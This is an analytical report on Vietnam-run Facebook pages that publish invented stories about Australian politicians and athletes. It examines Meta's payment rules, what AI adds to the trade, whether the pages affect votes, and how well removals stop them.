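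The most detailed test of the payment rules comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina. What to Fix and Raskrinkavanje, a fact-checking partner of Meta since 2020, studied 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. They compared the dates of the false ratings with the periods when Meta listed each page as earning. What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) found that 51 of the pages (18%) had belonged to at least one earning programme. Meta had invited nine repeat offenders to join its new programme, including the page that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked most often, 464 times.

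Some pages received up to 30 false ratings during a single contract, and the researchers found no consistent link between the number of ratings and the penalties. Of the pages that Meta stopped paying, 84% later got their earnings back. More than half of the suspensions ended within a month, and some lasted only two days. Meta sometimes barred a page from one programme while it could still earn from another. *Banned but still paid* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that Meta did not immediately respond to the findings, and the company had not answered What to Fix when the study was published.

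The study partly favours Meta, since 82% of these repeat offenders had no record of earning money from the company. But some may never have applied, so this does not show that Meta's checks kept them out. The study also relied on a single fact-checker in a small country, and Meta may have lifted some ratings under exemptions that the researchers could not see. Even so, the short suspensions are hard to reconcile with a firm policy against repeat offenders.

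Other evidence suggests the problem extends beyond Bosnia. Victoire Rio, who runs What to Fix, told the ABC she had previously found participants in the programme "affiliated with sanctioned entities". The organisation says it repeatedly notified Meta about accounts linked to pro-Russian actors under European Union sanctions. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta responded in July 2026 by restating its general position. Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* reports that Meta has also withdrawn from key parts of the EU's disinformation code that deal with repeat offenders' earnings.

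Even perfect enforcement of the payment rules might change little for the Vietnam-run pages, though, because the threat of lost earnings only works on people whom Meta pays. Against people it doesn't pay, Meta can remove pages or show their posts to fewer people, and its defence should be judged mainly on how well it does that.

### Networks older than the programme

Commercial hoax networks existed well before 2024. Fact-checkers were already writing about such pages in 2021, and in 2022 researchers described three Vietnam-based networks aimed at Americans. Neither Facebook's current payment programme nor its loosening of moderation in 2025 can therefore have created the trade.

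Facebook's earlier conduct could still have helped create the problem. In 2015 the company introduced Instant Articles, which opened publishers' stories inside Facebook instead of on their own websites. This let Facebook capture advertising money that had usually gone to Google, and it gave clickbait farms another way to earn. *Misinformation market* (2021), a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation into false claims about Covid-19, found that by January 2021 more than two dozen pages were using Facebook's creator or fundraising tools to collect money directly from their audiences. Facebook's rules already barred misinformation from these tools, and in November 2020 the company had agreed with the British government that nobody should profit directly from false claims about Covid vaccines.

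Facebook's enforcement has been slow for just as long. In December 2019 a newspaper investigation exposed a group of far-right pages as a business profiting from hatred of Muslims. Facebook removed several pages and promised to crack down. The Guardian's *Far-right 'hate factory' still active on Facebook despite pledge to stop it* reported that the operation was still running almost two months later.

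The critics' argument holds if it is about Facebook's practices over a decade, but it is weaker if it blames recent decisions. The new programme might explain the trade's growth. The programme more than quadrupled in size during 2025, the year the sports pages AFP reported on appeared. But the timing also fits other explanations. AI tools were improving that year, and the experts AFP consulted attributed the arrival of political clickbait in Australia to the country's growing polarisation.

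Meta's March 2026 change is a better test of whether its payments were the main reason for the Vietnam-run pages. If they were, the operators should have started making longer videos to hold people's attention. The examples AAP published up to November still mostly involve a short post and a link to a website with advertisements. AAP may have chosen cases that are easy to fact-check, but its examples suggest these operators were not pursuing Meta's payments.

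Facebook's conduct also does not explain why so many of the pages come from Vietnam. People in dozens of poorer countries can open a Facebook page and use a chatbot to write to Australians. Part of the cause must be local, most likely low wages and established companies such as BeeUp.

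## How much artificial intelligence adds

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI made an existing business cheaper to run, rather than making the Vietnam-run pages possible. Lead Stories attributes the nearly one million posts in the Dutch and Belgian investigation to "the mass deployment of artificial intelligence tools", but it was also writing about such networks before those tools existed. AI has probably let the operators target countries whose languages they cannot write, but they could already reach English-speaking Australia without it.

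### How reporters identified AI

AFP examined text, while AAP's reporters mostly examined pictures. Chen and colleagues did not name the detection tools behind their verdict of "likely machine-generated".

AAP looked for mistakes and for marks that image generators leave behind. Reinwald judged the picture of a weeping Anthony Albanese to be AI-generated partly because it did not look like him. Images from Hawks United, a Vietnam-run page aimed at supporters of the Hawthorn football club, were easier to identify as AI-generated. The page twice posted pictures of a Melbourne stadium on fire, and AAP FactCheck found the logo of Google's chatbot Gemini on them. The same logo appeared on pictures of a supposedly dead 27-year-old fan, who probably never existed.

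A visible logo is strong evidence, because an operator has no reason to add one. Mistakes are weaker evidence and will become rarer as image generators improve. In *AI images flood Facebook after anti-Hanson student protests*, Lee used both kinds of clue on fakes from August 2026. Google's checking tool found a hidden watermark in one crowd scene, and OpenAI's tool found identifying metadata in another. In *AI-generated protesters passed off as real Australians*, Summers examined videos of angry protesters and spotted a man using three hands to hold a placard that read "SEND THEM ARSK". The two articles show how AAP works, but they don't show what Vietnamese operators do. People in Sri Lanka ran two of the pages Lee examined, and Summers does not give a country.

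Marks on a picture can't be used to tell who or what wrote the story beside it, and some posts can be made without AI. 365 Daily News illustrated its story about Albanese insulting Peta Credlin with what Elmas calls a composite image, which anyone can make with ordinary editing software. The page also reused the wording of older posts, so it did not need a chatbot for the text.

### What a detector's verdict is worth

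Most text detectors are classifiers. A developer trains a program on examples of human and AI texts to tell them apart, then chooses a score above which the program flags a text as AI. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives (human texts flagged as AI) but more false negatives (AI texts the program misses). Some detectors also measure how predictable the word choices are and how much that predictability varies through the text, since language models tend to write more predictably and evenly than people.

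Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. The test used 495 human passages, all written before 2022, and two sets of 297 AI passages, each about 500 words long. AI models wrote one set from a short, plain request and the other by imitating the style of a particular author, given five passages by that author.

| Detector | Method | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
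|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Classifier with extra training on human texts that are easily mistaken for AI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | Surprise in the word choices, and how much it varies | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | Classifier trained on labelled human and AI texts | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

Epoch AI's passages were blogs, fiction and scientific writing, but other tests have included news. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero made any errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, some of them news articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that, in a larger check, a newer version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 ordinary web pages from a control period.

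The choice of tool matters a great deal, though. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors misjudged up to 78% of human text. Suppose that before any test an article is equally likely to be human or AI. The probability that a flagged article is AI is then:

share of AI texts flagged ÷ (share of AI texts flagged + share of human texts flagged)

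For Originality.ai, this gives 82 ÷ (82 + 4), or about 95%, even on the imitations. For an open-source tool with the worst error rate, it gives only 56%, even assuming the tool catches every AI text. So AFP's verdict is close to conclusive if it used at least one good commercial detector, but worth little if all its tools were poor.

AFP was right to test the articles rather than the Facebook posts. According to Chicago Booth, the commercial AI detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words. The Decoder adds that GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable to "humanizer" programs, which disguise AI text as human writing.

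For AI detectors, missing AI text is a bigger problem than flagging human text as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on only 10 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human. Detection is even harder in languages other than English. In the tests for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram caught 71% of the non-English AI texts, and an open model caught 36%. Anyone who ran these tools on the Dutch or Polish pages would probably underestimate how much of the material was AI.

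Even when a detector correctly identifies an article as AI-generated, the result also doesn't show what the AI did. An operator might invent a quarrel in Vietnamese and have a chatbot translate it, or ask the chatbot to invent the whole thing. A detector could flag both articles, though in the first case AI has replaced only the translator.

### Facebook's AI labels

Since 2024, Meta has added an "AI info" label to pictures, videos and sound recordings on Facebook if it finds standard AI markers in the file or if the uploader declares using AI. People who want to deceive have little reason to declare it, even though a Vietnamese law of March 2026 requires companies to label AI content.

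Nobody has reported whether the Vietnam-run posts carried these labels. AFP's April report doesn't mention them, nor do AAP's articles on Hawks United and the fake newspapers. The reporters may not have thought a label worth recording. Facebook could probably have labelled some of the posts, because AAP's reporters could see the Gemini logo.

AI labels would miss much of the deception. They describe only the picture, so a post with two real photographs and an invented quote would not get one. They also don't appear on the linked website, which carries the longer version of the story.

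### Volume, languages and pictures

The argument that AI made the pages possible rests mainly on volume. Vermanen and colleagues report that the Dutch-language pages published more than 1,200 posts a day for two years, mostly AI-generated or translated. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives a figure from before chatbots, when 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency, a propaganda company, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week during the 2016 American election, or about 2.5 per person.

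The earlier estimate for BeeUp was about 25 Dutch-language posts a day per employee, or roughly 175 a week. That is about 70 times the Russian figure, and it excludes posts for the other countries each employee covers.

The comparison exaggerates what AI does, because the Russians also had to maintain fake personas and argue with people, and because one story can supply many posts. The Credlin story appeared on 13 pages. If BeeUp reused its Dutch stories as often, each employee would need about two new ones a day for the Dutch pages, and six to eight for all three or four countries. Scheduling software would publish the repeats. Someone who copied and adapted old material could produce that many stories without a chatbot, at least in a language they knew.

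Language is therefore the stronger reason to think AI makes a difference. Without AI, a BeeUp employee covering three or four countries would have to write convincing tabloid prose in several European languages, which few people in Hanoi can do. Older translation software needs a text to translate, but a chatbot can also write the story and make it sound local. This matters less in Australia, because operators can take an American hoax already in English and change the names, as somebody seems to have done with the Kevin Rudd story.

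AI also lets operators make pictures of things that never happened. Without it, an operator has to find a real photograph and describe it falsely, as the Collingwood pages did with homeless shelters in Utah and British Columbia. That limits which stories an operator can illustrate, and a fact-checker can often find the original photograph. No real picture existed of Hawthorn fans fleeing a burning stadium, and someone used Gemini to make one. But an AI-generated picture may contain signs of how it was made, such as a watermark, a logo or an extra hand.

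AI has also made websites quick to build. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one group that used basic prompts and left them visible in the sites' code. Nobody has connected that group to Vietnam, but the case shows that an operator who loses a website can easily replace it.

Using AI does not necessarily make the pages' content good. Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts on the pages aimed at Canadians and found 54% to be false or unsupported. Nearly half were not, and an AI that only summarised real news would also have given the operators useful filler. State campaigns have had mixed success with AI too. *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), an NBC News article reposted on a forum, reports that the research company Graphika studied nine influence operations and found that all had increasingly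 adopted AI but often used it badly.

### A Russian-backed site before and after AI

The best measurement of what AI adds comes from a propaganda site rather than a clickbait business. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, as part of a Russian influence operation. The site helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated the story.

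Until September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September the wording became original, though the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article from that day ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers could therefore compare the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

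After adopting AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline. Comparing with the slow months would have made AI's effect look larger.

The site also drew on a wider range of sources. It could now take a mainstream article from Fox News and have the model add the cynical tone its operators wanted, or translate Russian state media into English. Leaked notes show that AI also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use. The researchers' measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it averages how many topics each article mixes together, so it reflects the range of the whole site only indirectly and is less convincing evidence than the wider choice of sources.

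To test persuasion, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analysed the responses of 880 American adults. After reading an article, participants rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. People at other outlets had written the older articles, so the AI versions were about as persuasive as professional partisan writing.

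Wack and colleagues do not know what the site cost to run, and they cannot rule out that its operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people. The persuasion test covered one subject and used articles based on existing reports, so it provides little evidence of how persuasive an invented story about a shouting match in the Australian Senate would be.

The study supports the view that AI makes the trade cheaper. By a rough calculation from the study's totals, DC Weekly was already publishing about 70 copied articles a day before it used AI. If its staff stayed the same size, AI cut the labour per article by a little under 60%, which is a large saving.

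Original wording was another benefit, because searching for a sentence no longer led to a source. The Australian pages make little use of this benefit. They publish near-identical text under a dozen names, which makes it easy for AAP to connect them.

### The trade before chatbots

In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran scores of websites that published invented and copied stories about the American presidential election. The owners earned money from advertising, and many of the stories favoured Donald Trump because those drew the most readers from Facebook. The Vietnam-run pages do something very similar with Pauline Hanson, except that they use AI.

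Vietnamese operators were also using politics to attract audiences before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. One of the spam networks that Lead Stories wrote about in 2021 circulated a video about supposedly fraudulent votes. In January 2022 ISD described a Vietnam-linked network that built American audiences with QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. Such an audience could be worth money even without a website, because pages can be sold with their followers on what ISD calls a lucrative black market.

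The same business model worked in Europe in mid-2022. Science Feedback's *Germany-based network of websites and Facebook accounts amplify clickbait content* describes German- and English-language pages that had gathered millions of followers. The pages hid their connection to one another, posted conspiracy theories among other clickbait, and earned money from Google's advertising service and online sales.

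These cases show that people could make money this way without a chatbot, but not that the trade would have grown as large or reached as many countries without one. That growth depends partly on how much each story costs to produce. A salary of $500 a month is about $3 an hour, so a story that takes an hour to write costs $3 in wages, and one that takes five minutes with a chatbot costs 25 cents. On the earlier illustrative assumption that 100,000 post views earn $30, the first story needs 10,000 views to cover the writer's wages and the second needs about 830.

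Cheaper stories let an operator profit from a small page or a small country. But copying a story is as quick as generating one, so AI saves the most where there is nothing suitable to copy. This applies more to a market such as the Netherlands than to Australia, where operators can borrow from the much larger supply of American hoaxes. It also applies to fresh local news, such as Hanson's suspension from the Senate, which no American template would fit perfectly.

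Publishing more stories does not necessarily bring more readers. The posts on the Dutch-language pages collected 27.3 million emoji reactions and 8.9 million comments, an average of only about 29 reactions and 10 comments per post. If readers have a fixed amount of attention, doubling the number of posts mostly divides the same attention among more of them. The operators still gain if extra posts cost almost nothing to make and one occasionally spreads widely, but their income would grow much more slowly than their output.

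### Comparing workers with and without AI

The operators' business records could settle most of this. A company such as BeeUp would know how many people it employed each month, how many new stories they produced and what the websites earned. If earnings per worker rose several times over after the company adopted AI, while it expanded into countries it had previously ignored, that would be good evidence that AI made the present network possible. If each worker produced far more stories but earned the company about the same, AI would mainly have filled Facebook with posts that few people read.

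Outsiders could partly estimate how much AI adds by applying the DC Weekly study's method to a Vietnamese website running since 2021. They would use a good detector to find when AI text first appeared, then count distinct stories, rather than posts, before and after that date. They could also run the detector on articles from before November 2022 to measure how often it wrongly flags this kind of writing.

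Measuring how much AI adds would require comparing operators who adopted it with others who had not adopted it at the time. Meta loosened its moderation and expanded its payments to creators in 2025, and either change could have increased output and earnings without AI.

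## Whether the pages change what Australians believe or how they vote

The pages have fooled some Australians. Nobody has shown that they changed anyone's vote, though the research that could rule out an effect has not been done. There is little evidence for the popular claim that foreign accounts explain One Nation's rise. Some of the harm the pages cause is unrelated to elections.

### What followers, views and comments measure

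Reinwald wrote that the three fake newspapers aimed to mislead hundreds of thousands of Australians. The pages together had about 36,000 followers, and even their more successful posts were shared only hundreds of times and seen by only thousands of people. They could still have reached hundreds of thousands of people, because Facebook shows posts to people who don't follow a page and the pages published many times a day. But the same few thousand people may have seen most of the posts, and only Meta could check how many people the pages reached.

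Arguments about influence often slide from one of four quantities to another.

| Quantity | What it counts | Evidence from pages aimed at Australians | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | Accounts that subscribe to a page | About 36,000 for the three fake newspapers | Some may be fake, or left over from the page's earlier subject |
| Views | Times a post appears on a screen | Tens of thousands for the false message about Hanson's health, over four pages | One person can produce several views, or scroll past without reading |
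| Belief | People who think the story is true | Comments, and calls to politicians' offices | Nobody has surveyed the readers |
| Votes | People who vote differently because of the story | None | Believers may already support the politician whom the story flatters |

Follower counts are the least useful of the four measures, because many followers can be fake, as Vermanen and colleagues found on the Dutch-language pages. The three newspaper pages also used to be Emmerdale fan pages, so some of their followers may be British viewers of the show.

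Engagement is better evidence of an audience, and most posts get little of it. Even the Dutch-language pages' average of about 29 reactions and 10 comments a post probably overstates what a typical post gets, because a few popular posts can raise the average substantially. If one post in a hundred drew 2,000 reactions and the other 99 drew nine each, the average would be about 29.

Pages in English may draw more engagement. Posts in the Canadian study drew roughly seven times as much on average. Neither AFP nor AAP has published an average for the Australian pages. Their examples are mostly posts that spread widely enough for a fact-checker to notice, so the "thousands of shares" in AFP's report are the top of the range.

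A false story with many views may change few votes. Suppose that 50,000 Australian voters see one, a fifth of them believe it, and 1% of those believers vote differently because of it. That makes 100 votes, spread over 150 federal electorates. The rates are invented, and a story seen after months of similar ones might persuade more people than one seen alone. But the effects of many posts don't simply add up, because later posts can't win over a voter who has already switched to One Nation.

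### Signs that readers believe the stories

The usual evidence that people believe the pages is the comments on their posts. *AI deepfakes are warping Australian politics*, published by Women's Agenda, quotes several comments on a fake image of Hanson posted by a fan page called Voices of the Nation. One reader wrote "You go Pauline YES YES YES", and another wrote that supporters were behind her "all the way". The magazine concludes that far too many people took the image at face value.

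Perhaps they did, but these comments would read the same if the writers had merely liked the picture. Jean Burgess, a professor of digital media at Queensland University of Technology, made a related point about Danny Bones, a fictional British rapper who appears in anti-immigration campaign material. According to RMIT, she thinks people's sense that Bones is authentic may depend less on believing he exists than on finding his songs "true to experience". A One Nation supporter might similarly applaud an invented speech because it sounds like Hanson. People who recognise a fake may also scroll past without commenting, which would leave believers overrepresented in the comments.

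The calls to politicians' offices are more convincing evidence that readers believed the stories. After the stories about Hanson's health, she posted that worried members of the public had contacted her office. She and Peta Credlin both told the ABC that they had been dealing with enquiries about deepfakes, though neither said how many. Contacting an office takes some effort, and few people would ask after the health of a politician they knew to be well, so the calls establish that some readers were deceived. They are poor evidence of political persuasion, since people who worry about Hanson's health probably liked her already.

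A false story about an ordinary-looking member of a minority may do more to change opinions than one about a famous politician. AAP reported that Inside Australia, a page run from Sri Lanka, posted AI-generated videos of Muslims and immigrants complaining or demanding special treatment, including one of a woman angry that her protein bar isn't halal. A screenshot from one of the videos, shared by another page, drew more than 15,000 comments, many of them negative and apparently sincere. The Vietnam-run page's false claim that Fatima Payman owed $75 million drew just over 600. Most Australians have a settled opinion of Pauline Hanson and can look up what she said. They have no such way to check an invented Muslim woman, and may remember her as one more example of how Muslims behave.

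Ika Trijsburg of the Australian National University told Chen and colleagues that polarising material online "can sway electoral behaviour" at the local level, where it is "much less entrenched". This is plausible because many voters know little about their council or state candidates, so one rumour could form a large part of what they know. But a false story about a council candidate would interest only a few thousand people, and an operator in Hanoi paid by the click would earn more from stories about Hanson. These pages therefore have little reason to cover the elections where a false story might matter most.

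Victoria's election on 28 November 2026 doesn't settle whether the pages influence voters. One Nation won more primary votes (first preferences) than Labor, according to The Queenslander's *‘Ready to govern’* (2026). Some people had expected it to help the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, into minority government. New England Times' *One Nation in Victoria managed a strong primary vote* (2026) says they were wrong, because the party won few seats in the lower house. Australians rank the candidates, so a party can win many first preferences and still lose most seats if other parties' voters rank it low. AAP examined only one false story about a Victorian politician before the vote, so the pages seem unlikely to explain a result of this size.

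### What research on false news has found

The best-known studies are American and rather old. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 US presidential election. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of about 1,500 Americans with posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency from the same election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and that those users were mostly strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

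Allcott and colleagues (2024) tested Facebook's effects more directly in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*. From a sample of nearly 20,000 Facebook users, they paid a randomly chosen group to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero. Staying off Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the difference did not reach the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

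These results give good reason to doubt that false posts swing elections, but they apply less clearly to Australia in 2026. Twitter in 2016 mostly showed people posts from accounts they followed. Facebook now shows many more recommended posts, which could carry a false story beyond the small group that seeks such stories out. American presidential voters also have unusually firm loyalties. Australia makes voting compulsory, so people with little interest in politics vote too, and a stray headline might influence them more. But compulsory voting also leaves little room for false news to affect who votes.

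The most relevant recent experiment concerns X rather than Facebook. The study, published in *Nature* and summarised by RMIT, randomly assigned active American users in 2023 to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became nearly 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration. They also became over 7 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The algorithm had led them to follow more right-leaning accounts, and they kept following those accounts after switching back.

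The X experiment is evidence against the strongest sceptics, because it shows that weeks of a changed feed can shift political opinions. But it changed everything people saw on X, most of which was probably real people arguing rather than invented news, and it found no significant effect on which party people identified with. A Vietnam-run page that adds a few posts a week to somebody's feed should have a smaller effect than a change to the entire feed, unless invented stories are much more persuasive than ordinary political posts. The Russian-backed articles that Wack and colleagues tested did persuade people, but participants had to read them and were asked for their opinions straight afterwards.

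Evidence from Australia is thinner. The University of Canberra's *Digital News Report: Australia 2025* found that 74% of respondents were concerned about what is real and fake online, one of the highest shares of any country surveyed. That measures worry, which news coverage of fake pages can increase. Main (2025), writing just after the May 2025 federal election, judged that Australia was "proving resilient to disinformation" while becoming more polarised. In The Nightly's *Bots influencing discussion on social media with AI images*, the acting electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, says the many elections held around the world in 2024 produced very few actual AI incidents. Both judgments predate the sports pages, so they aren't evidence about those pages.

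Main also cites an estimate by the company Cyabra, which analysed X accounts discussing the 2025 election and judged about one in five to be fake. That figure doesn't measure reach, because a fake account with no readers counts as much as one with a million.

### Whether foreign accounts explain One Nation's rise

One Nation won 6.4% of the vote at the May 2025 federal election. By June 2026 it led the national polls for the first time, according to *How far would Australia propel Pauline Hanson's One Nation?* (Pearlman, 2026). Peter Whish-Wilson, a Greens senator, told the Senate that a "massive international misinformation and disinformation machine" had driven this rise. He called the party's jump from 5% to 30% an anomaly unprecedented in Australia, according to MacroBusiness' *Greens* (2026). Klan (2026) wrote in *Sham Hanson "news" sites push Rinehart propaganda* that the surge corresponded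 with the spread of pro-Hanson material on pages whose owners are unknown.

The claim has also been satirised. Overell's *I've had a gutful, Pauline for PM, says Indonesian bot farmer*, published on the satirical website the Betoota Advocate, reports the opinions of a made-up contractor hired by shadowy operatives to manipulate Australian feeds. Its poll figures of 30% and 31.5% are close to the real polls of that month, so a careless reader could easily mistake the rest for reporting.

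Foreign accounts could be the main cause only if they had reached a very large number of people. One Nation's rise from 6.4% to 30% is nearly 24 percentage points, or about 3.5 million of the more than 15 million Australians who cast valid votes in 2025. The three fake newspapers and the deleted "Team Pauline Hanson" group had about 86,000 followers and members between them. Even if each were a different Australian who had switched to One Nation because of what they read, they would account for about 2.5% of the rise. People who join a group called Team Pauline Hanson mostly support her already. The known audiences are far too small to support the claim, but their size alone doesn't disprove it, because there are many more pages and posts travel beyond followers.

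The accounts would also need to have been active before people changed their minds. The Queenslander's *Coalition voters flirt with 'anti-woke' One Nation* reports that Newspoll and Essential both had One Nation at 15% in early November 2025, then a record for the party. AAP's first examples of the swimming pages inventing stories about Australian politicians date from about a month later, so the party's support had more than doubled before those pages turned to politicians. Other foreign accounts may have started earlier without anyone noticing, and the story that Mollie O'Callaghan would boycott the Olympics was already circulating in October. Still, something other than the swimming pages' stories about politicians must explain the first part of the rise.

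One Nation's support in Newspoll later jumped from 24% in mid-May 2026 to 31% at the start of June, according to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, which links the change to an unpopular federal budget. The pages had been publishing much the same material for months, so they don't explain a jump in those few weeks. One Nation fell two points in Newspoll after Hanson's speech to the National Press Club on 17 June, a change within the poll's margin of error.

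The Nightly reported a YouGov analysis from late 2025 of people who had voted for the Coalition in May but no longer planned to. Of these, 54% intended to vote One Nation, and a third of that group were 65 or older. YouGov's polling director, Amir Daftari, called it basically a protest vote against their own party. The Coalition's troubles could explain why these voters left, and they could have learned of those troubles without seeing a fake page.

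Their age complicates the sceptics' case, though. *Less Than You Think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) found that Americans over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites in 2016 as the youngest adults did. Older Australians who had already lost patience with the Liberals may well be the people most likely to see and believe a Vietnam-run page. The pages could have helped some of them move to One Nation sooner, or made it harder for the Coalition to win them back, but nobody has measured either effect.

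Political researchers mostly attribute One Nation's rise to domestic causes and world events. In SBS's *‘The perfect storm’*, Jordan McSwiney of the University of Canberra lists the cost of living, crises abroad, a terrorist attack in Australia and the Coalition's dysfunction. Alex Fein argues in an essay for redbridgeintel that the rise is not organic, but concedes that no operation could have taken hold this way if the major parties had met people's material needs.

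Fein's evidence for foreign influence is that people in focus groups have been repeating near-identical pro-Hanson talking points for months. Her account deserves serious attention because she works for RedBridge, a research firm that runs such groups. But participants could have picked up the same lines from Hanson's own videos, television or Australian campaigners, and Fein notes that voters rarely know where a clip came from. She also describes a wider operation of paid video clippers, billionaires and international political networks. If that operation does shift votes, most of the effect may come from parts of it unconnected to Vietnam.

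MacroBusiness' *Why won't the Greens mention the "I" word?* (2026) explains that Whish-Wilson relies on the ABC's March investigation. That investigation showed that foreigners were posting large numbers of flattering pictures of Hanson on Facebook, but it did not study the voters who saw them. Klan noticed that the increase in fake stories coincided with Hanson's rise in the polls, but the two would also coincide if the accounts had no influence. Operators who want clicks will post more about Hanson as she becomes more popular, so her rise in the polls may have caused the increase in fake stories.

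One Nation's support is real. Copland's *Could we see a Pauline Hanson led government in 2028?* notes that the party won 22.9% in South Australia, where it had historically been weak, and then easily won the federal by-election in Farrer in May. Fake accounts can't vote, so bots alone can't explain the party's support in the polls. To find out whether the pages influenced those voters, researchers would have to follow the same Australians over time and record, with their consent, what Facebook showed them. The claim that the pages change votes would be much more credible if people who saw the pages later moved to One Nation more often than others of the same age and former party who hadn't.

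### Harm that does not depend on votes

Dali Kaafar's argument that a content farm can do damage without meaning to is strongest for the people named in the stories. Hanson benefits from many of the posts, yet she has had to tell the public that she isn't ill. Payman has faced invented accusations of corruption and invented insults in her own voice. Elmas found that pages run from the Philippines as well as Vietnam had shared the false Barr interview, and described Payman as a repeated target. Four of the five people that 365 Daily News targeted most often are women, and two of those, Payman and Penny Wong, were born overseas. AAP has not counted the targets of all the pages, so this pattern may be specific to that page.

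People outside politics are less likely than politicians to be heard when they deny a false story. *Foreign social media page uses Australian politics to push fake news* (The New Daily, 2025) reports that Vietnam-run pages also made false claims about Gus Lamont, a four-year-old who disappeared in outback South Australia in September 2025. Polls would not measure the harm such posts do to a missing child's family, or the harm done by false death reports in the Netherlands and Belgium, whose subjects included a television chef and several members of the two royal families. Relatives may see such a report before they can reach the person, and a correction a day later doesn't undo the distress it has already caused.

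The stories about O'Callaghan and Lia Thomas did several kinds of harm. Anyone who believed them would think less of O'Callaghan, or admire her, for something she hadn't said. They also cast Thomas, a transgender woman, as a threat. Trans readers would have seen a champion's supposed hostility and strangers cheering it.

These posts also appear to have been viewed more than most of the political ones. AAP counted several million views for the O'Callaghan claim, compared with thousands for the posts about the Bondi attack and tens of thousands for the false message about Hanson's health. The pages may be more likely to have changed attitudes to trans people in sport than to have changed how people vote, though no survey has tested this either. Readers had far more chances to see the O'Callaghan story, and many would never have met a trans athlete who might contradict it.

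The effect on trust in real news is harder to establish. A page called The Australian benefits from a real newspaper's reputation, and readers who discover the trick might trust the newspaper less. The AIMN's *How AI ‘pink slop’ is hijacking Australian news and threatening election integrity* (2026), a reprinted Monash University release, describes a related practice. Bots copy stories from established Australian news outlets and republish them next to partisan material, which the researchers call pink slop. The real reporting makes the material beside it seem more credible. Nobody has connected those bots to the Vietnam-run pages.

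The University of Canberra's 2025 survey found that 43% of Australians trusted most news most of the time, slightly more than the year before. But the survey predates the sports pages, and a national average could hide a loss of trust among the people who see these pages most. Distrust can also help politicians. Once voters know that invented quotes are common, a politician recorded saying something damaging can call the recording a fake, and some supporters will believe that claim.

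## Whether removals, fact-checks and laws stop such pages

Nobody has stopped the pages for long. Meta took down 13 of them in March 2026, after AFP asked about them, but AAP was still finding others in November. Fact-checks often appear days after a post and rarely reach every copy of a story. No Australian law in force requires Facebook to remove a political story just because it is made up. Cutting off the websites' advertising income looks more promising, but nobody has reported trying it on the sites aimed at Australians.

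### Removing the pages

Both AFP investigations led Meta to remove pages that journalists had identified. The Japan Times (2025) carried the first report, on the American baseball pages, on 20 October 2025, shortly before the World Series. AFP had given Meta a list of 32 pages, and a spokesperson replied that the company was investigating the pages and their administrators. AFP later wrote that its work had prompted removals, but it didn't say how many. The list covered only baseball, although the same network also targeted fans of American football, ice hockey and basketball. Unless Meta also removed the administrators' other pages, the administrators kept much of their audience.

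Meta's second set of removals was the 13 Australian-themed pages. Chen and colleagues had tracked "over a dozen", so Meta may have removed nearly all of them. Meta said the pages broke its rules, but AFP doesn't report which ones. Knowing this would be useful, because a rule against hiding who runs a page would also apply to similar pages, unlike a rule against one false story.

A removal sets the operator back, because several of the Australian pages had tens of thousands of followers and a new page has to gather or buy its own. For a large operator, the loss may be small. BeeUp's 25 employees look after about 68 pages each, so an average page needs to earn only about US$7 a month to cover a Hanoi salary of $500. Losing 13 pages earning that much would cost less than $100 a month. The pages AFP reported on were probably worth more, and nothing connects them with BeeUp, but the calculation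 shows why a business with hundreds of pages can treat removals as a running cost.

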